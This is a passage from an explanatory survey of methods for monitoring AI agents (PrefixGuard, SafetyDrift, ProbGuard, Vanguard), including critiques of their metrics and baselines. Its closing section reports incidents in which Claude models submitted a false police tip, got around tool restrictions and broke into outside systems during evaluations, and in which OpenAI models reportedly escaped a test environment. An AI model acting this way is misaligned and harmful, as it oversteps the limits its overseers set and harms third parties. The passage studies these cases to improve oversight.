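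The researchers also cut each failed run back to the step that AgentForesight flagged, told the agent what had gone wrong, and let the team of agents continue. After this, 66% of the failed runs succeeded. The researchers did not compare this with a plain retry. Many of the failed runs were originally successful runs with a mistake inserted, so cutting out the mistake would often be enough to make them succeed again.

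*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on runs labelled only as successes or failures. The monitor estimates the risk that a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. It is a small recurrent network that reads the text, tool names and results of each step. A language model helps set up the data format beforehand, but the monitor doesn't call one while the agent works.

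The failures occurred naturally in recorded runs on four benchmarks of web browsing, customer service and computer tasks. The training sets had between 4,233 and 24,077 runs. With the nominal false-alarm rate set at 10% of successful runs, PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The actual rate was roughly 7% to 13%. Two anomaly detectors trained only on successful runs, DeepLog and LogBERT, caught 8% to 56% of failures at the same nominal rate. This suggests that a company should train its detector on examples of failure if it can get them.

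How early the alarm comes depends on what the monitor predicts. On the web-browsing benchmark, a version that predicted failure within three steps caught 51% of failures, with an average lead time of 3.5% of the run, or about a third of a step in a typical nine-step run. A version that predicted failure at any later point caught 66%, with an average lead time of 40% of the run. Both averages include missed failures, which Huang and colleagues count as a lead time of zero.

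The long lead times may partly reflect the monitor's familiarity with the tasks, since every task in the test set also appeared in training. TerminalBench, the largest of the four benchmarks, has only 89 tasks, and the monitor saw about 270 training runs for each. It could have learned which tasks agents usually fail and raised alarms on those tasks before anything had gone wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

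The table compares what the monitors need. Their scores can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different runs and different kinds of failure.

| Monitor | Training data | Failures caught | False alarms (share of good runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor | normal runs from the same setup | 54% | 17% |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 normal runs, plus artificial anomalies to set the limit | 86% and 93% on artificial anomalies | about 9% and 4% |
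| AgentForesight | 1,940 runs, with the faulty step marked in each failure | 77% | 2.4% |
| PrefixGuard | 4,233 to 24,077 runs marked as success or failure | 56% to 93% | about 7% to 13% |

Most of these tests count a run as good if the agent completed its task, but an agent can complete its task while breaking rules. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules, one of which was that a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The agent had broken at least one rule in 21 of the runs (8%).

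## Predicting safety violations from recorded runs

A monitor can also learn from recorded runs labeled by whether the agent broke a safety rule, then estimate at each step how likely the agent is to break one soon.

### How safe steps add up to a violation

Checking each step on its own can miss harm that depends on an earlier task. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a computer to render lighting for a video game, and later plans to install a newer graphics driver to train a model. Driver updates are routine, but this one would break the lighting software.

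*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) found that agents often lose track of long interactions, so steps that are safe on their own lead to an unsafe result. The study tested seven models, now outdated, with real software in an isolated environment. Of the runs that reached the risky part of the task, an LLM judge rated 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) unsafe. Checks of the resulting files and websites found unsafe outcomes in 32% to 52% of these runs. Some tasks included a malicious user or colleague, so the figures do not measure only accidents.

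### How SafetyDrift describes a run

SafetyDrift, the monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori, reduces everything the agent has done so far to three values:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials
- tool power, the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network
- reversibility, whether its actions can be undone: fully, partially or not at all

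Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If the database search returns only internal data and the working file can be deleted, the feedback run looks like this:

| Step | Data exposure | Tool power | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. search database | internal | reading | safe |
| 2. read emails | sensitive | reading | mild |
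| 3. write file | sensitive | writing files | mild |
| 4. send email | sensitive | network | violated |

The last step is a violation because the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. Data exposure and tool power never go down during a run, so the current state contains some of the run's history.

However, the state does not record the order of events. Suppose an agent looks something up on the web, reads customer records, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. All three conditions hold, so this counts as a violation under the rules even though no data has left the company.

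### The chance of a violation within a few steps

A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances by counting 2,375 moves between risk levels in 285 recorded runs:

| From | to safe | to mild | to elevated | to critical | to violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
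| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps in three main ways. It can go there directly (0.13), stay at mild for one step first (0.74 × 0.13 = 0.096), or pass through elevated (0.13 × 0.07 = 0.009). The total probability is about 0.235. The route through critical adds almost nothing.

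Over five steps, the risk is 46.3% from mild but only 29.5% from critical, which seems the wrong way round. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the table mixes different kinds of task. Agents at the mild level were disproportionately often doing communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each category. The five-step risks are then:

- **communication**, such as client letters and press releases: 85.1% from mild and 96.9% from elevated
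- **data handling**, such as preparing reports: 56% to 67% from every level
- **system administration and code debugging**: below 5% from every level

The paper calls a level a "point of no return" if this risk is above 85%. The name is misleading because an agent that has read customer emails can still leave the personal details out of its summary.

The Markov assumption is only roughly true. The current level alone predicts the next one correctly in 75.3% of cases, and adding the two previous levels raises this to 83.6%.

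### Why the model makes a violation certain

In the model, every unsupervised agent eventually breaks a safety rule. This result follows from the model's design and is not a forecast for real tasks.

A state of a Markov chain is absorbing if the chain cannot leave it. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that if a chain can reach an absorbing state from every state, it will eventually end up in one. In its example, a man walks at random along a street with his home at one end and a bar at the other, and stays at whichever he reaches first. From the corner nearest his home, he has a 3/4 chance of ending up at home and a 1/4 chance of ending up in the bar. If he could not stop at home, he would always end up in the bar.

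In SafetyDrift's chain, "violated" is the only absorbing state, and there is no state for a finished task. If an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, as in the table, and a 13% chance of finishing, its chance of ever reaching a violation is 7/(7 + 13) = 35%. Without a finished state, that chance is 100%.

In the actual data, 171 of 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally finish and stop, and that the risk within the expected length of a task matters more. But their five-step risk estimates also assume that the run continues for five more steps. Runs averaged 8.3 steps, so the estimates can be too high for an agent that has nearly finished.

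*TraceToChain*, a method from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), models success and failure as separate end states and tests whether the recorded runs fit the model.

### The test results

The 357 runs came from 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories. Claude Sonnet did each task five to ten times in a simulated environment. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept 72 runs for testing, of which 38 contained a violation:

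| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms (share of safe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| LLM judge, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. These are impressive results, but the paper's totals for each category suggest a simple explanation:

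| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |

A rule that flags every run in the first two categories and no others would catch 180 of the 186 violations, with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs, without using any information about what the agent did.

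The researchers chose the test runs to have about the same proportions of each category and outcome as the full set. A proportional sample would contain 36 violations in the first two categories, two in the others, and four safe data-handling runs. The rule would then catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor.

This is only arithmetic on published figures, and the paper does not break down the monitor's results by category. But the five-step risks support the same conclusion. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the monitor would flag every data-handling run from the start and never flag a technical one. It would also catch every violation in a communication task, because an agent has to pass through the mild or elevated state first, and the five-step risk in both is far above the threshold.

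Two other results fit this explanation. Adding the previous risk level to the monitor's inputs did not change its detection or false-alarm rates. In 19 extra runs with a different model, Claude Haiku, violations occurred in every communication run, 60% of data-handling runs and no technical runs.

### Safe and unsafe runs of the same task

A better test is whether a monitor can tell a safe run from an unsafe run of the same task. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 327 such pairs. Their monitor is a language model that reads each proposed action and then allows it, asks the user a question or stops the agent. It flagged only the unsafe run in 75.5% of pairs. The small model they trained it from did so in 36.4%, mostly because it flagged both runs in 55%. A rule based on the type of task would score 0%, since it treats both runs alike.

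The category totals don't show whether SafetyDrift's warnings come at a useful time. A rule that flags all communication tasks would raise the alarm before the agent had done anything, which amounts to banning those tasks. SafetyDrift typically doesn't warn until the run reaches the mild level. In the feedback run, that would be when the agent reads the emails, two steps before the leak. But the agent has to read the emails to summarise them, so stopping it there would also prevent a harmless summary.

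Gu and colleagues mark three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. They count an alarm before the first point as a mistake. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that the two setups with the best coverage warned of 84 of 86 unsafe events, but across both models tested, the most common outcome was a warning that came too early.

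### An uneven comparison with the other monitors

The same rules define SafetyDrift's risk levels and the violations in the test. The LLM judge had to match the violation labels without access to the rules or to data on how often each kind of task led to a violation. If it correctly classified an email as containing no personal details, the test could still count this as a missed violation, because the rules depend only on which tools and data the agent used.

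The keyword monitor's low detection rate is odd, because it flags every email and web request, and no violation of the twelve rules can occur until the agent has used the network. It should therefore catch nearly every violation by the time it happens. The paper says that keyword alarms often come too late, so it probably counts only alarms raised before the step with the violation. But if a monitor checks an email before the agent sends it, an alarm at that step is early enough.

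The judge in the SafetyDrift test was Claude Haiku, and newer models with access to earlier steps do much better. Gu and colleagues tested several on 4,033 runs from five collections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to intervene in time in 18.0% of unsafe runs and flagged 17.5% of safe ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 22.2% and 11.5%. These results show that Haiku was a weak baseline, but they don't show that either newer model would beat SafetyDrift, because the runs were different.

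SafetyDrift's speed advantage is also smaller than the reported factor of 60,000. Looking up a probability takes less than a microsecond, but fixed rules can classify only 85% of steps, and a language model has to classify the rest. If each call to that model takes 588 milliseconds, as the judge does, SafetyDrift averages about 88 milliseconds per step and is about seven times as fast as the judge.

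### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, also predicts violations with a Markov chain. An expert writes yes-or-no questions for each kind of work, and each possible combination of answers is a state. The chain uses these states instead of general risk levels. For example, if a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up.

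The probabilities again come from recorded runs. In the stove example, 184 recorded moves started with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, or about 17%. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible move so that a move missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

At each step, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, it would intervene at a probability of 0.86.

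The first test used a driving simulator. The software that drove the car combined neural networks with hand-written code and did not use a language model. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven scenarios at every threshold:

| Threshold | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

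The 38.66-second warning in the abstract came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A threshold of 0.3 is more useful because it gave no false alarms and still gave more than six seconds of warning in four of the seven scenarios. In the other three, the warning was under a second, and each check takes about 0.1 seconds. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that an older monitor, REDriver, usually warned later, but the comparison is not fair because they give no false-alarm rates for REDriver.

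The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

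Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe runs and safe successes add up to 100%, so every run seems to have been one or the other. If so, stopping at a threshold of 0.5 prevented 47% of the unsafe runs but also 31% of the successful ones. At 0.9, it prevented 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the successful ones. The four settings correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.63, not much better than guessing.

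Warnings worked much better. They reduced unsafe runs by 65% but task completion by only 20%, probably because the robot could continue after a false alarm.

ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each task, so differences between categories cannot distort its results the way they can distort SafetyDrift's. But the researchers ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs of a task more alike, so the chains may have partly learned which tasks usually go wrong.

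Each chain came from only 30 runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs per driving scenario, and 530 to about 100,000 per household task, to be 95% confident that the predicted probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. Even these estimates hold only if the yes-or-no questions capture everything relevant about the agent's past. SafetyDrift's accuracy at predicting the next risk level improved little after about 200 runs, but that total covers all 40 tasks together.

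### How much of a run a prediction needs

A monitor can also predict violations by reading the run's text. Xiong and Hao's team trained a language model, Vanguard, to write a short forecast of how a run will continue and then judge whether the agent should go on. They tested it on three collections of tasks that included both deliberate attacks and risky plans. Without a monitor, an average of 43% of these attacks and risky tasks ended in harm. With Vanguard, the share depended on how much of the run it could see:

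| Part of the run visible | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| First 25% | 28.0% |
| First 50% | 17.5% |
| First 75% | 12.1% |
| All steps so far | 7.2% |

Without the forecast, the rate of harmful outcomes rose to 12.3%, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. When Xiong and colleagues gave Vanguard a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%, only slightly lower than with the forecast, so better forecasts would not have prevented many more harmful outcomes.

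Early prediction was hardest for long computer tasks with risks in the agent's plan. When Vanguard had only the first quarter of each run, 49.8% of these runs still ended in harm, compared with 7.5% when it had every step so far. In many of these runs, evidence of a problem appears only after the first quarter.

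## How timing and run length distort a monitor's results

A monitor can seem to respond to an agent's behaviour when it mostly responds to something else. SafetyDrift, for example, seems to have responded mostly to the type of task. The time between steps and the number of steps in a run can also mislead in this way.

### Scores that fade with time

Every monitor that accumulates evidence needs a way to discount old evidence. The EWMA and the CUSUM discount it a little with each new reading, while other monitors discount it by elapsed time, with a half-life in seconds. The two approaches are equivalent for a factory sensor that takes a reading every ten seconds, but not for an agent, because its steps come at irregular intervals.

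*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studied a monitor that estimates how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place. Eight fixed rules turn the agent's actions into changes in modelled emotions. Frustration is scored from 0 to 1 and fades towards 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The alarm is on whenever the score is 0.7 or above.

The test used 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 steps, in which a coding agent fixed software bugs. The records contained no times, so Modgil replayed each run with a fixed gap between steps and tried nine gaps:

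| Gap between steps | Runs that reached 0.7 | Steps with the alarm on (median run) | Alarms per run if it fires only on crossing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 16 | 0 to 2 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 150 s or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agent did exactly the same things in every row. With gaps of up to one second, the alarm came on during every run and stayed on until the end, but with gaps of a minute or more, it was almost or completely silent.

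To check that the emotion model was not the cause, Modgil repeated the test with a much simpler score, which only counts errors:

new score = old score × 2^(−gap/150) + 0.15 if the step had an error

The score cannot exceed 1, and the alarm level is again 0.7. With one second between steps, each step keeps 2^(−1/150) = 99.5% of the old score, so five errors in a row bring it to 0.74 and set off the alarm. A score of 1 takes 77 seconds without an error to fall below 0.7, which is 77 steps, more than any of these runs had.

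With a gap of 60 seconds, each step keeps only 2^(−60/150) = 76% of the score. Even if every step had an error, the score would level off at 0.15/0.242 = 0.62, so the alarm could never go off. The recorded runs confirmed this, as the simple score stuck at the alarm level in all 20 runs with no gap and never reached it with gaps of 60 seconds or more.

Modgil's solution raises an alarm only when the score rises past 0.7, and not again until the score has fallen below 0.5. It fired 0 to 3 times per run in every test, which spares staff a stream of repeated alarms. But it still raises no alarms at long gaps, as the last column of the table shows. The score itself is also unchanged, so a single alarm is no more likely to be correct than the first of many was before.

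A CUSUM that counted errors by step gave identical alarms at all nine gaps because its formula does not include time. But it was not a good alarm. It was on for 26 steps, apparently in the median run, because it subtracted only 0.1 per step while 9% to 64% of the steps in these runs had errors.

### How long the gaps are in practice

Modgil also timed five live debugging runs. The median gap was 1.53 seconds, 90% of gaps were below 2.33 seconds, and the longest was 15.9 seconds. When Modgil replayed the 20 recorded runs with these real sequences of gaps, the alarm came on and stayed on in nearly all of them. But the sample was only 65 gaps, from a small, fast model (GPT-5.4 mini) working on small code repositories.

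Steps take longer in ordinary use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 steps from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The model alone took a median of 4.9 seconds per step, so at least half of the steps were more than three times as long as Modgil's median gap. One step in ten took over 20 seconds of model time, and one in a hundred took over three minutes of tool time. The median and the 20-second figure both fall between 1 and 30 seconds, the range in which the alarm in each of Modgil's 20 runs switched from mostly continuous to mostly silent.

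Waiting for users also lowers the score. In the same data, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes. That pause reduces Modgil's simple score from 1 to 0.68, which switches the alarm off even though the agent has done nothing in the meantime. One wait in ten was longer than 20 minutes, which would reduce the score to almost zero.

Modgil has since corrected several claims. The first version of *Bistable by Construction* stated that real coding agents work at a pace that keeps the alarm on. The second version limits this claim to the setup Modgil measured and mentions a later study with slower agents and shorter sessions, in which the score never reached its maximum.

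*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* corrects Modgil (2026), which reported near-constant alarms in five runs and attributed them to the agents' failure to recover from difficulty. An audit later found that the replay software had set every time gap to zero, so the frustration score never faded, and none of the eight rules could lower it either. The alarm counts are still correct, but because the score could only go up, they are not evidence about whether agents recover.

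Dubey's CUSUM and AMDM's moving baselines avoid this problem by counting in steps, which is also the better default for a new monitor. The time between steps is still worth logging separately, because an agent that sends 100 emails in a minute may be a much bigger problem than one that sends them over a day, and a monitor that only counts steps cannot distinguish the two. Normal gaps differ between tools. Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheWise* that tool run times in Claude Code sessions varied by orders of magnitude, but that tool type and arguments explained much of the variation.

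The log also has to include failed steps. Claude Code reports successful and failed tool calls through separate events, and the logger that Modgil first released for it recorded only the successful ones. An error-counting monitor that used this log would never have seen a failed command. (Modgil's own timing runs used a different logger and were complete.)

### How far run length alone can go

Suppose a monitor gives every step a random score and rates each run by its highest-scoring step. If failed runs have 20 steps and good runs have 10, then when a failed run is compared with a good one, the highest of their 30 scores will be in the failed run two times out of three. The monitor's AUROC is therefore 0.67, even though its scores are random.

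*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* measures how much run length explains in practice. Its test collection, SILENT-Bench, includes 660 customer-service runs of Llama 3.1 8B with simulated airline and retail customers. A run counts as a success only if the company's database is in the correct state at the end, and only 64 runs succeeded. In most of the others, the agent stopped early without an obvious error, often by politely handing the customer over to a human.

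The main monitor reads the model's internal activations. Just before each step, it takes 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer and converts each to a z-score, using averages and standard deviations from successful runs only. The step's score is

√(average of the 4,096 squared z-scores)

and the run's score is that of its most unusual step. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this ignores correlations, which 64 runs would be far too few to estimate.

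The researchers compared this monitor with simpler signals, some of which use no information about what the agent did:

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
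| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The number of steps predicted failure better than every other signal except the activations. To see how much of the activations' score came from length, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the transcript's length, then used only the part of the score that the line did not explain. The AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the activations contain information about failure beyond length, but part of their original performance came from length.

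The paper's significance test compares the activations with transcript length, the weaker of the two length baselines. The activations beat the stronger baseline, the number of steps, by 0.07 overall, 0.21 on retail tasks and only 0.014 on airline tasks. An airline that had to host its own model to read the activations would have gained almost nothing over counting steps. Results were also mixed in seven tests with maths and finance questions, where the activations did better than transcript length in four, tied in one and did worse in two.

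The two weak results in the table are limited evidence about text monitors or judges in general. In a smaller collection, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, so the signal depended heavily on the simulated customer's half of the conversation. The judge, Mistral Small 24B, labeled 99% of the runs failures. It could read the conversation but not the database. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same polite hand-over as a failed one. Judging would be much easier with access to the database.

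### Why length is an unreliable sign of failure

Failed runs were longer than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the shop. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found a similar reversal in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs were longer than the same agent's successful runs, but shorter than other agents' successful runs on the same task.

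This is probably because hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so a long run is partly a sign of a hard task. The comparison within a task is also imperfect because the runs come from different agents, and a better agent may spend more steps checking its work. Length is a poor guide to what an agent is doing. On one task, one agent took 37 steps and fixed the bug with a single edit, while another took 36 steps, made 28 syntax errors and failed.

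Developers should therefore report how much better their monitor does than run length alone. For finished runs, that means giving the AUROC of the step count next to the monitor's AUROC. This does not work for a live monitor, because nobody knows yet how long the run will be, and all runs at step 12, for example, have the same step count.

A fairer baseline for live use is a step limit, which raises an alarm on any run that exceeds a set number of steps. If 5% of normal runs take more than 40 steps, a limit of 40 has a false-alarm rate of 5% per run. Suppose this limit catches 45% of failures and the monitor catches 60% at the same false-alarm rate. The monitor then improves detection by 15 percentage points. A monitor can also add value by catching agents that stop too early, which a step limit cannot do.

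### Whether a failure has an onset

A detection delay is only meaningful if the failure has an onset. In SILENT-Bench, the researchers could not verify an onset for most failures.

The researchers checked this by replaying each failed run. After every step, they applied the correct actions for the task to the database as the agent had left it. If this produced the correct final state, the task was still recoverable. The decisive step is the one that made the task unrecoverable, such as a wrong booking that the correct actions could not undo.

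Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that ruled out success. In the others, the agent simply stopped, and the labels in the collection put the failure at the step where it gave up, which is almost always near the end. As a result, a rule that always picks the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases for the three Llama collections tested, and did better than every method that read the run. On failures with a verified decisive step, simple rules of this kind scored 44%, against 42.5% for guessing, which scored that high because the runs were very short.

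The 11% share depends heavily on the agent and the task, and also on the definition. It was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In two other benchmarks it ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom support. If the definition only required that the correct patch could still be applied, not that the tests pass, 52.4% of the coding runs had become unrecoverable instead of 7.6%.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether a particular coding agent could still have succeeded partway through a run it failed. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and counted how often it solved the task. An agent that has misunderstood a bug may have little chance of recovering, even though a perfect programmer could still fix everything.

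In all 47 runs, the researchers found a point after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. Such a point is expected in a failed run, since the chance of success ends at zero. The shape of the decline is more informative. In some runs, most of the drop came at one step, while in others it was spread over many. A gradual decline has no single onset, so any detection delay measured for it would be partly arbitrary.

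LLM judges were bad at finding the step where a run's chance of success fell most. Four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, named 162 steps as the first mistake, and only seven of these were that step. At two thirds of the named steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success did not fall at all. The two GPT-6 judges also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. When the researchers restarted runs at the point their measurements indicated, the expected success rate rose from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's label brought no improvement. These errors matter when developers use judges' labels to train monitors or to measure their delay.

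These results cover only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and about a quarter of the runs were unusable because replaying them gave different results. The method also requires far too much computation for live monitoring, so it is better suited to checking a sample of labels.

People also disagree about when to intervene. Modgil asked three trained annotators to mark the steps in a 56-step coding run at which someone should have intervened. They marked 8, 6 and 15 steps. Two annotators agreed on six steps, and all three agreed on none. If they had marked the same numbers of steps at random, about four steps would have had at least two marks. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

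One run is too little to show how much people disagree in general, and this one was a hard case because the agent struggled for a long time but eventually fixed the bug. The instructions probably also contributed to the disagreement. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 steps and had to start again after Modgil explained that interventions should be rare. People may agree much more on when an agent sent out confidential data. But if a test of a monitor uses one person's opinion of when to intervene, a second person should label some of the same runs to show how closely any monitor could be expected to match the labels.

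### Rare failures and old reference data

Failures are rare in normal use, so it matters where a company sets the alarm limit of a monitor like the one in SILENT-Bench. An appendix of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* gives detection rates for a version that combines activations, tool errors and text. For a company with 1,000 runs a day, of which 1% fail, they imply:

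| False-alarm rate (share of good runs) | Failures caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 of 10 | 99 | 6% |
| 5% | 5.8 of 10 | 50 | 10% |

The stricter limit is better here because it halves the false alarms and misses only one more failure every two days. If 5% of runs failed, 38% of its alarms would be correct. But the limits come from only 21 successful runs, so a single run crossing the limit changes the measured false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. The paper recommends using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

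The appendix also describes a test of outdated reference data, in which the researchers raised the agent's temperature from 0 to 0.7 without collecting new data. The AUROC for airline runs fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and new reference data brought it back to 0.814. This is a small loss compared with Dubey's test, in which reference data from a different model left the monitor close to chance. However, the appendix gives only AUROCs for this test, which don't show whether the old alarm limit produced more false alarms than intended.

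Failed runs in the reference data did little harm to the activation monitor. When they made up 30% of the data, its AUROC stayed at about 0.84, while the text signal's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. An agent that gives up early behaves normally until then, so most steps in a failed run are still good examples of normal operation.

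## What is known from monitors in real deployments

Unlike researchers running experiments, a company that monitors its own agents does not usually know which runs went wrong. Companies have published more about the problems they found than about how well their monitors work. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops the GPT models.

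### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out for Anthropic. One page belonged to a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case. Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

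The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Only the delay in detecting the tip is relevant to monitoring. Fortune gives the dates of the tip and the notification, but not when or how Anthropic discovered the tip.

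The full title of *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, contrasts "81 Days or Nine". This is the one clue to how much of the delay came before detection. The nine days are probably the time between Anthropic's discovery and its message to the police. If so, detection took about 72 of the 81 days, or nearly 90% of the delay.

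A statistical monitor would probably not have been faster. Filling in forms on unfamiliar websites was a normal part of this job, so the tool calls, timing and text length may all have looked ordinary. A fixed rule against submitting forms on live websites would have blocked the tip, but also many harmless example tasks. An LLM judge could have recognised the problem if it had read the page as well as the action.

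Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude: submitting a sensitive form, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around the limits of its fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

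Most of these actions are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence may be easier to see in telemetry than the false tip, because a blocked or failed call often comes before the workaround. But agents also recover from ordinary errors by trying something else, so an alarm on this pattern could often go off during normal work.

### Searches of old transcripts

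Anthropic has published more detail about four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching old transcripts. It began looking in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches:

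| | First search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 141,000 | about 481 million |
| Method | search by an AI agent | scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4, all already known |

The first search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth incident among them. The incident dated from January, so it went undetected for about seven months. It was missed because nobody had checked those transcripts, not because of the alarm limit or the quality of the judge.

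In the wider search, the first stage looked for clues such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, to Claude for a second stage of review. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also had a lot in common, since the same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

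The wider search covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and Anthropic published its result about seven weeks after the false tip. Even if the run with the tip was among the 481 million transcripts, the published result could still be correct, because it includes a severity condition and Anthropic considers the actions in its October report much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

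None of the four incidents was goal drift in the sense used here. Anthropic writes that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". They broke into real systems to complete their task, so a monitor that only compared their actions with the task could have rated the runs as normal.

### Anthropic's routine monitoring

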